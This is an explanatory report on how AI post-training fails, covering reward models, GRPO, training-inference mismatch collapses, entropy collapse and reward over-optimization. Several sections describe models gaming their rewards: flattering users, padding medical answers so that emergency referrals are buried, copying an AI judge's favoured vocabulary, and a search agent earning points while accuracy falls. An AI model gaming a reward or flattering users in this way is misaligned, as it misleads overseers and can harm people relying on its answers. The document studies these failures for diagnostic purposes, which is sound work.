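# Self-Revealing and Silent Failures in AI Post-Training

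## How post-training works and when a failure is visible

Developers build a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large dataset to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a web page. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, mostly by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to raise the scores.

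The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. Training can raise the score while making the model worse, or damage the model so badly that the score collapses. A self-revealing failure, such as a model printing gibberish, shows up in checks the developer already makes, like glancing at the outputs or the training charts. A silent failure passes those checks because the charts and outputs look normal or even better than before.

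### The training loop

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the training loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, and the model writes one or more responses, called rollouts. The term also covers longer sequences of actions, such as an attempt to repair a program. A grader scores each rollout. The training program then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with new prompts.

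The grader usually returns a number without reasons. If long answers happen to score well, the update makes the model more likely to write them, even if nobody intended to reward length.

A score of 0.7 means little until one knows what the model usually gets on the same prompt. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a popular way to settle this, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model writes a whole group of rollouts for each prompt (64 in their experiments), and the algorithm compares them with one another:

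advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*The post-training instrument cluster* (Von Csefalvay, 2026) gives an example in which four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the successful rollout and lowers it for the tokens in the others. If all four rollouts earn 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

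Under this formula, a fault that lowers the reward of every rollout in the group by the same amount cancels out, so training does nothing to remove it. The formula also means that training reinforces a rare success very strongly. If one rollout in 64 fools the grader and the others get zero reward, the successful rollout's advantage is almost 8.

Many training runs also keep a frozen copy of the starting model. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from the copy's, which limits how much training can change the model and also affects which exploits persist. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these penalties have become less common since developers began using rewards computed by a program.

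Supervised fine-tuning is a form of post-training that doesn't use the loop. It gives the model example prompts with good responses and trains it to reproduce those responses. OpenAI takes them from both people and existing models. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning.

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains that a simple loss function does this without reinforcement learning.

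### Where the score comes from

People can grade a model's outputs directly, but they are slow. The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of AI-graded training that includes medical advice, needed more than 150,000 scores for each model, even though the models were small. So developers train a reward model, which predicts human raters' preferences and scores outputs in their place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000. A reward model learned from the rankings and then scored rollouts on a third set of 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which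 has 175 billion.

Feedback from users costs even less to collect. OpenAI has used clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a reward signal. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up merely because the response agrees with them.

A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than from a reward model's learned preferences. The program checks whether the code passes its unit tests or the final number matches the answer key, but it checks very little else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning earn the same reward if both end in the right number.

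When no program can check the answer, developers increasingly use another AI model as a judge. The judge typically receives a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and decides whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a teaching assistant who sometimes marks homework wrongly. No oracle exists that always gives the true verdict, and people and AI models only approximate one.

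Plesner and colleagues trained small models under different AI judges and found that a judge's accuracy was only loosely related to how well the model learned. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, a model trained under GPT oss 20B scored 0.37 and one trained under Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the researchers' reference judges. Training under a very weak judge left one model well below its starting score. The reference judges were also AI models and may make some of the same mistakes as the judges they assessed. Still, a judge's overall error rate looks like a poor guide to the effects of training under it. Which errors the judge makes, and whether the model can find them, plausibly matter more.

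### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what the developers want from the model, and it is usually too vague or too much work to score. Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not serve that objective. The general principle comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, now better known in a popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Early in a training run, a higher score tends to mean a better model. Later, the easiest way left to raise the score may be to exploit the grader's mistakes.

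Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains that a model that hacks its reward also earns higher scores on new prompts, so testing it on more prompts with the same grader will not expose the problem.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible randomized behaviours, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives training no signal to learn from. By this definition, nearly every useful score is hackable in principle. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as hacking only if the score was a reasonable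 stand-in to begin with and the true reward ends up below a stated threshold. Without these conditions, training on a plainly absurd score would count as hacking, and so would any result short of perfection.

A threshold on the true reward leaves out cases in which nothing measurably declines. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports one such case in a system that looked for defects and explained its findings. A revision to the system's written instructions raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The revision did not change the system's weights, but training can exploit the same weakness. The looser definition covers this case, which a developer would want to know about.

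### What a training dashboard shows

A training program logs dozens of numbers as it runs, and developers watch them on live charts. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a slide deck from a course on post-training, lists the main ones along with signs of trouble. *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of the RLinf training library, also includes the gradient norm.

| Quantity | What it measures | Typical sign of trouble |
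|---|---|---|
| Reward | The average score of the current rollouts | Spikes, swings or a collapse |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens | A crash towards zero, with nearly identical outputs |
| Gradient norm | The strength of the push that the latest batch gives to the weights | Sudden jumps |
| Output length | The average number of tokens in a rollout | A climb that never levels off |
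| KL divergence | The distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the frozen copy | An explosion, or no movement at all |

In Lambert's illustrative figures, KL divergence rises gradually from 0 to somewhere between 2 and 5, and anything above 10 is a warning. However, a developer may have no KL chart to check. The widely used training tool documented in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* leaves the KL penalty off by default, and it doesn't log KL divergence when the penalty is off. It does log the fraction of prompts on which all rollouts earned the same score, which is the share of the batch from which the model learned nothing.

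The reward chart is the easiest to overrate. Von Csefalvay warns that average reward can rise while the model gets worse at its task, so the chart cannot establish whether the model has improved. Absolute reward values can still be informative. Where a program checks the answers, an average reward of 0.25 means that a quarter of the rollouts passed. Von Csefalvay therefore goes too far when he calls absolute values meaningless under GRPO on the grounds that the algorithm uses only differences within a group. All five quantities describe the score, the update or the outward form of the outputs, and none measures the true objective.

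### Visible to which check?

Whether a failure is visible depends on how the model is checked. Suppose a speech model is rewarded when a transcription program recovers the right words, and training teaches it to speak in a slow, flat drone because the program transcribes a drone without mistakes. A team that looks only at transcription accuracy would see a record score and miss the fault, though anyone who listened would hear it within seconds.

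Whether a failure is silent depends on the checks a developer makes. The same failure can be self-revealing at one company and silent at another, and a new test can make a silent failure self-revealing without any change to the model. Silent failures can also occur when the score itself is sound. Lambert lists programming mistakes, such as attaching the reward to the wrong token, that let training continue while the model learns the wrong thing.

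Four kinds of check matter for the cases that follow. Training curves require no extra work and show collapse clearly. A person can check individual outputs in a few minutes and notice gibberish, a distorted image or a droning voice. Statistics over many outputs reveal habits that can't be seen in a single one, such as a phrase becoming ten times as common, but somebody has to decide what to count. Held-out evaluations and behavioural tests measure what the model does in chosen situations, and their results are never used as a training reward. They can come closest to measuring the true objective, but they cover only what their designers thought of. OpenAI's pre-launch review combines several of these checks: test sets, hands-on sessions with experts (which staff call "vibe checks"), and trials on a small share of users.

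*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a failure that showed up on one check but not on another. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using an AI judge that marked each answer against a checklist. On HealthBench's own checklists, the usual score for such work, the model rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had written and the researchers had kept out of training, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI judge produced both sets of marks, so the gap comes from the criteria. Because the training reward added up the points, a reminder to drink water could earn as much as the correct decision about an emergency, and it was far easier to produce. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

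A length chart would have given some warning, since answers had grown to four times their former length. It would also have led to the wrong repair, because cutting the answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged. When AI judges compared answers side by side without a checklist, they mostly favoured the untrained model. No clinicians marked the answers, so the size of the medical harm remains uncertain.

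The two cheapest checks, the reward curve and a glance at the outputs, combine into a grid. The examples are invented.

| | Outputs look good | Outputs look bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward rises** | A shop's chatbot, trained on customer ratings, writes warm, clear replies that promise refunds the shop does not give. | A summarizer whose reward model overvalues the word "crucial" fills whole lines with it. |
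| **Reward falls** | A maths tutor starts to drop minus signs. Each solution reads well, and the answer checker rejects it. | An oversized update breaks a coding model, which prints one bracket over and over. |

Successful training also belongs in the top left cell, so a developer who has only these two checks cannot tell the chatbot that gives away refunds from one that has improved. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total collapse. If they are right, much of it will belong in this cell too.

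A fluent failure is not always hidden, and a hidden failure is not always fluent or harmful. The tutor's errors are fluent and would mislead a pupil, but they show up at once in the reward curve. A model that opens a third of its answers with "Certainly" is fluent and does almost no harm, but someone who reads only one answer will not notice the habit. If a model starts producing garbled Finnish, but nobody at the company reads Finnish and no test covers it, its Finnish users will be the first to find out.

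## Training runs that collapse

A reward crash is the easiest training failure to notice, because the chart shows the reward rising for hundreds of updates and then falling, sometimes to zero. The cause is harder to find, because a badly chosen setting, a faulty reward and a numerical fault in the training software can all produce the same curve. Researchers understand the numerical fault best, and they call it training-inference mismatch.

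### Two engines, two probabilities

Training programs usually run the model on two pieces of software. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine, such as FSDP, then computes the update to the weights. Both load the same weights, so they should give each token the same probability, but they rarely match exactly. Computers round the result of every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The two engines add in different orders, and a single engine may change its order when it handles a larger batch.

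*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a competition maths problem. The inference engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". In place of "that", the training engine gave its highest probability to a colon and a line break. The two engines almost agreed on most of the other words.

Such gaps matter because the update depends on how probable each token was when the model wrote it. GRPO and similar algorithms often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model has already changed slightly by the second update. To allow for this, they multiply each token's share of the update by an importance ratio:

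importance ratio = probability under the current weights / probability when the model wrote the token

The lower number should come from the inference engine, which wrote the token. Some programs take it from the training engine instead.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that reads and generates both text and images, shows how large the error can get. In some rollouts, a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens differed by only about 0.001 on average. The inference engine would generate such a token about 40 times as often as the training engine, so the token's share of the update should shrink by the same factor, but a program that assumes the engines agree leaves it at full size.

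The model then continues the rollout from a token that should hardly ever have appeared, so the later text becomes unreliable too. Training on these rollouts adds noise to the updates, and the gradient norm rises sharply. Entropy also rises sharply as the model spreads its probability over more tokens, and the reward falls. In the LongCat-Next runs, the mismatch, the gradient norm and the entropy all rose together, which fits this account but doesn't establish which came first.

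The mismatch between the training and inference engines is larger in mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, whose output may be quite different. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a model with 24 such layers. On average, the two engines chose different experts in 3.7 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The raw scores behind the probabilities differed by more than 0.5 in 9.87% of cases, compared with 0.003% in an ordinary model. Routing explains only part of this gap, because even when the engines chose the same experts in every layer, the differences were about three times as widely spread as in the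 ordinary model.

### Isolating the cause

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces an inference engine called VeXact to test whether mismatch causes collapses or merely accompanies them. VeXact shares its model code with the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two engines produce probabilities that are identical down to the last bit. It is slower than vLLM, but it allows researchers to compare two runs that differ only in the engine that generates the rollouts.

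They first used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights on maths. The run with vLLM improved until about step 280. Its training reward then dropped from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a maths competition used as a held-out test, dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact reached a reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534. Mismatch alone was therefore enough to make this run collapse. The result also held in a 1.7-billion-weight model and, under GRPO, across three random seeds and in a small Llama model. All of these experiments used maths problems.

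In the GRPO runs, one cause produced quite different curves. When the program took the denominator of the importance ratio from the training engine, the reward slid from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and fell almost to zero shortly after step 1,660. When the program correctly took the denominator from the inference engine, the reward sank to about 0.4 but never crashed. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, had no spike of similar size. The reward in the VeXact run stayed at about 0.93.

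The correct number did not help more because the training engine still computes the update using its own slightly different version of the model, and part of the improvement does not carry over to the engine that generates the text. In a small test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the direction set by the reward, compared with none when using VeXact.

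The usual warning signs also appeared late or not at all. In the run that eventually went to zero, KL divergence (measured between the model before and after an update, not from the frozen starting model) stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The gradient norm spiked only later. Under REINFORCE, by contrast, the loss and the gradient norm both jumped as the reward fell.

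### Output length as an early warning

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a metric that changes before training collapses, and chose output length. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on maths problems. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed near step 300, as the gap between the two engines widened.

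Longer responses give small disagreements more room to add up. Zhang and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting error in the gradient:

error ≤ C × T²

T is the length of the response, and C depends on how much the engines can differ on a single token. Tripling the length raises the limit ninefold, although the actual error may stay well below it.

To prevent the collapse, Zhang and colleagues halve the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at regular intervals. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the length surge occurs. In the smaller model, the surge came at step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while 250 only postponed the collapse. In the larger model, the surge came at step 90. An interval of 160 worked best, and 204 lowered the AIME score. The recommendation is based on two models from one family and one set of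 maths problems. Length can also jump for other reasons. The medical model's answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* became four times as long without any crash.

Cutting the learning rate tenfold from the start also kept the mismatch small. So the size of the mismatch between the engines depends on how training has changed the weights. VeXact stopped collapses by removing the mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues stopped them by making smaller updates. A collapse plausibly needs both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it.

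Other fixes have had mixed results. Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's share of the update by the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's, capped so that no single token dominates. Zhang and colleagues tried several corrections of this type, and only this one, applied token by token, prevented the collapse. In the *LongCat-Next* runs, it delayed the explosion in entropy by only a few steps, so the team filtered the data, removing cases in which the two probabilities for a token differed by more than a set amount. In the VeXact comparisons, it came close to the mismatch-free run when the program also rejected whole rollouts with a large total mismatch. Switching to FP16, a number format that rounds more finely than the usual BF16, did not prevent the collapse in *Beyond Precision*.

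### Entropy collapse

Entropy can also collapse, which means that the model puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step and its rollouts become almost identical. For a choice between two tokens, entropy is about 0.69 if they are equally likely and about 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed runs, mentions a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. It also covers runs in which entropy collapses and then explodes, and it advises checking the entropy, the spread of the rewards and the output length first.

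Identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. Such a run may show no spike, only a flat reward, and a developer might conclude that the task is too hard. The developer can quickly tell the two problems apart by checking the entropy chart and reading a few rollouts. Those checks would help less with another failure that Verma reports, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

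A model with low entropy can still perform well, because learning to solve a problem can concentrate the model's probability on fewer next tokens. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the model with the best test results had an entropy of 0.071 late in training, while a model that scored nearly four points lower had an entropy of 0.220.

A model's answers can also become less varied without the reward collapsing. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies self-consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The researchers drew 32 answers to each of 128 problems and used a separate reward model to pick the best. This best-of-32 accuracy fell from 0.603 before training to 0.526 afterwards, with a drop in all six runs. Picking the best of 32 answers helps only if the answers differ, so accuracy probably fell because the answers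 became less varied. A bonus for exploration raised accuracy to 0.569, but the gain appeared in only five of the six runs and was statistically significant in some tests but not others.

### A collapse that did not repeat

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions and state how confident they were. In one 60-step run with Gemma 4 (E2B), a small model from Google, accuracy fell to zero. The format reward, which a model earns for laying out its answer correctly, also fell to zero, and the loss and gradient spiked.

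The team then repeated the run with the same random seeds and settings, and the second run did not collapse. They used the second run for their results and reported the first in an appendix.

A seed fixes the random choices in a program, such as which training examples come first, but not the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. Two runs with the same seed can therefore differ in the last digits early on and drift apart from there. That explains how a collapse can fail to repeat, but it doesn't show that mismatch between the engines caused this one, because Tan and colleagues did not measure that mismatch. They knew that Gemma runs were fragile and had already set the format reward at 5 points, at least ten times its value in their other runs of this kind, because a large format reward seemed to make collapse less likely.

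Tan and colleagues' Llama runs collapsed more consistently, and the cause is just as uncertain. A model with 3 billion weights collapsed under all four reward formulas they tried, which suggests that the reward was not the cause. They suspect the training algorithm and a tight limit on output length. They also trained a model with 8 billion weights with the maximum gradient norm cut to a tenth of its usual value, to rule out oversized gradients, but it still collapsed.

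*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports something similar in world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. With the same seed and settings, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card and not on another. The outcome of a single run is therefore weak evidence of whether the settings are safe. The validation loss, which measures error on data outside the training set, kept improving through the collapses.

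### Mismatch without a crash

A developer would investigate any of the crashes above, but mismatch can also limit how much a model improves while its training charts look stable. Yu and colleagues found this when they compared ways of correcting mismatch. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, three times with each method, and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table shows some of the results for Qwen1.5-MoE, the model in which correction made the most difference. The training reward is the average over the third pass through the data.

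| Correction | Training reward | Highest gradient norm | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 28.93 |
| None | 0.732 | 2.5 | 30.99 |
| FP16 | 0.740 | 3.2 | 31.02 |
| Full ratio, no cap | 0.829 | 69.5 | 32.48 |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 0.861 | 3.6 | 31.40 |
| Ratio capped at 1.13 | 0.780 | 8.5 | 8.88 |
| Tokens with ratios outside 0.5–5 dropped | 0.859 | 2.8 | 34.18 |
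| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 0.867 | 3.0 | 34.78 |

The ratio here is the training engine's probability for a token divided by the inference engine's. The last row is the method Yu and colleagues propose. It caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability, so the cap is 2.15 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 1.02 for one at 0.99. They vary the cap because the same numerical disagreement changes the ratio a lot for an uncertain token and very little for a near-certain one, so a fixed cap mostly limits uncertain tokens.

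The uncorrected run did not crash and had the lowest gradient peak in the table, but it gained only two points over the untrained model, while the best correction gained almost six. The run with the full ratio had by far the most unstable gradients and still beat the uncorrected run. The uncorrected run's reward of 0.732 looks low only beside the other runs, and a developer who trained the model once would have had nothing to compare it with. Leaving the mismatch uncorrected lowered scores less in the other two models, by 1.3 and 1.6 points. The proposed method's lead over the next best is small enough that chance could explain some of it.

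The cap of 1.13 did the most harm. It affected about as many tokens as the best method, but the wrong ones. The final models scored far below the untrained model on average, though the three runs differed widely. Yet the reward, averaged over a whole pass, was higher than the uncorrected run's. A late crash may explain part of the gap between the reward and the test scores, since the test used only the final weights.

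## Text trained on a flawed score: from gibberish to fluent error

Training software can work perfectly and still ruin a model if the score is wrong. Text models trained on flawed scores used to produce broken sentences that anyone could spot. Current models more often write fluent sentences that are worse in some other way. One reason is the KL penalty, which developers adopted partly to prevent broken sentences.

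### Early cases, 2017 to 2019

ROUGE, a common automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used reinforcement learning to raise this score on summaries of news articles. It compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary supervised learning and one trained with a mixture of both methods. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

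| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, opened with two good sentences and ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.58.

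The mixture also trained the model to predict the words of human-written summaries, which got rid of the fragments but not the factual errors. The mixed model's summary described Button as Nico Rosberg's team-mate, but in the article Rosberg's team-mate is Lewis Hamilton. The supervised model had also made things up, so reinforcement learning did not introduce the problem. But without the fragments, a reader skimming the summary would no longer notice anything wrong.

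Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. In one test, the reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Without a KL penalty, the model continued every passage with nearly the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such outputs 99.97% positive. The main experiments used a KL penalty, and the continuations stayed readable.

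The penalty also affected the outcome of a bug in the same project. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training rewarded the text that human raters would score lowest. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would normally produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, because the model stayed close to natural language. Since the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage.

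Anyone who read one output would have noticed the problem, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run, just as workers can pull a cord to halt a Toyota production line.

Another fault in that project was much harder to see. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The team suspected that raters favored copied sentences because they were easy to check. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate (55 of 60, by the researchers' count). However, the researchers had wanted the model to learn a richer idea of a good summary, and they could not tell from the raters' preferences that it hadn't.

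### Over-optimization measured, 2022

Over-optimization means training past the point where a higher score still means a better model. Measuring it takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. It compared pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 100,000 of these comparisons to train and test smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then trained a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the scores both reward models gave its outputs. The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the score from the gold model rose and then fell.

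A simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, the score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and has lost its entire gain by about 148.

Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

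The falling gold score points to an error other than simple noise in the reward model, such as overrating text unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the reward model's score equaled true quality plus independent noise, and both varied equally. Picking outputs that score 2 points above average would then gain about 1 point of quality. Half of the apparent gain would be false, but quality would still rise with the score, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall.

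The gold model was still a stand-in for people, but Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that used real preference data. They split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained the language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score no longer raised the other's.

Direct preference optimization has the same problem, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to this method and similar ones, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

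### Why a KL penalty lets fluent failures through

A KL penalty makes gibberish expensive but costs a fluent fault very little, and a short derivation shows why. For a given prompt, training with the penalty looks for the output probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, whose probabilities are π_ref(y), and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] has the same value for every output, which gives

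π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The ideal result of training is thus the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as Bayesian inference, in which the starting model supplies the prior beliefs and the reward acts as evidence. Dividing the formula for one output, A, by the formula for another, B, shows that A ends up more likely than B only if

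r(A) − r(B) > β × [log π_ref(B) − log π_ref(A)]

The table applies this rule to three invented answers to one prompt. It uses a β of 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues chose for news summaries.

| Answer | Log-probability under the starting model | Reward advantage needed to overtake the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | −40 | – |
| Flattering | −42 | More than 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −200 | More than 16 |

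Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores for the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, a reward model could easily overrate flattery by 0.2, but overrating gibberish by 16 would be an enormous error.

Suppose a model only ever gives two answers, one flattering and one honest, and the flattering one scores 0.5 higher. The starting model flatters 12% of the time and the ideal trained model 95% of the time. The KL divergence between the two models is only about 1.8, far below Lambert's warning level, so the KL chart would not reveal the problem either. More generally, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

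If the developer drops the penalty, β and both thresholds are zero. Any reward advantage is then enough, and the ideal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, even if they are gibberish. A real run may never get that far, because it starts from the original model and learns only from outputs it generates. It cannot jump straight to a string with a log-probability of −200, so it has to pass through intermediate outputs that each score higher than the last.

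The example also compares single outputs. There are far more ways to write gibberish than to answer honestly, so a full calculation would compare the total probability of each kind of output.

The KL penalty also did not make the score more trustworthy in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At a given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold score about the same but raised the smaller reward model's score, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty worked like stopping the run early. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

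### Over-optimization in a current model

Quality also rises and then falls in recent, much larger models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 35 billion weights on two tasks, for 200 steps each. One was replying to counselling patients, with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model based on people's preferences between stories. Both reward scores kept rising, but on outside benchmarks, counselling quality fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 by the end of training, and story quality fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

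A person reading one output might have found nothing wrong, but by the end of training about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling benchmark's score for natural, varied language fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 in the last quarter of training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. Most of the damage was therefore to style, and the results are less informative about whether the advice became unsafe.

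The researchers then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the worse one showed a fault they had already found. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs barely changed, rising from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained against the new reward model, the benchmark score rose and fell as before, and the trained model developed mostly different faults. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how a reward model will score the unusual outputs that training produces.

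Wang and colleagues also report that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, they report, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train other models against them.

Baldo and colleagues had more success by having a separate language model read rollouts during training. Every five steps, it examined 32 rollouts and could describe one new habit that the reward model seemed to favour. An AI judge then checked every rollout and deducted 0.5 from its reward for each listed habit it found. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both higher than the original method reached at any point. However, the approach works only after a habit has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty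 was added for them.

### A search agent that failed silently, then visibly

A reward with several parts can fail even if each part measures something useful. Verma trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five parts:

- points for overlap between the model's answer and the correct one
- points for answers supported by the retrieved passages
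- a penalty for using the search tool too much
- a penalty for repeating searches
- a penalty for malformed commands

Verma added these together, so a wrong answer could still earn points for citing passages and searching sparingly, which are often easier than being right. The run went as follows, where exact match is the share of held-out questions that the model answered correctly word for word.

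| Step | Training reward | Exact match | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Support from passages improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Support at about 88%, with about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Outputs ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

The failure was silent at step 1,000. The reward looked healthy and the answers appeared to rest on evidence, so only the held-out questions revealed it. By step 1,302 it was obvious on the charts. The figures show that reward and accuracy had split by step 1,000, though Verma's account dates the split to step 1,302. A developer who waited for the crash would have started looking at least 300 steps too late.

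Verma blames the structure of the reward for both the falling accuracy and the crash, because doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse. This explanation fits the falling accuracy better than the crash, since a run in a later comparison that also added the parts of the reward together got worse but did not crash. Very long outputs can also accompany a crash caused by numerical mismatch, so this one may have had a separate cause.

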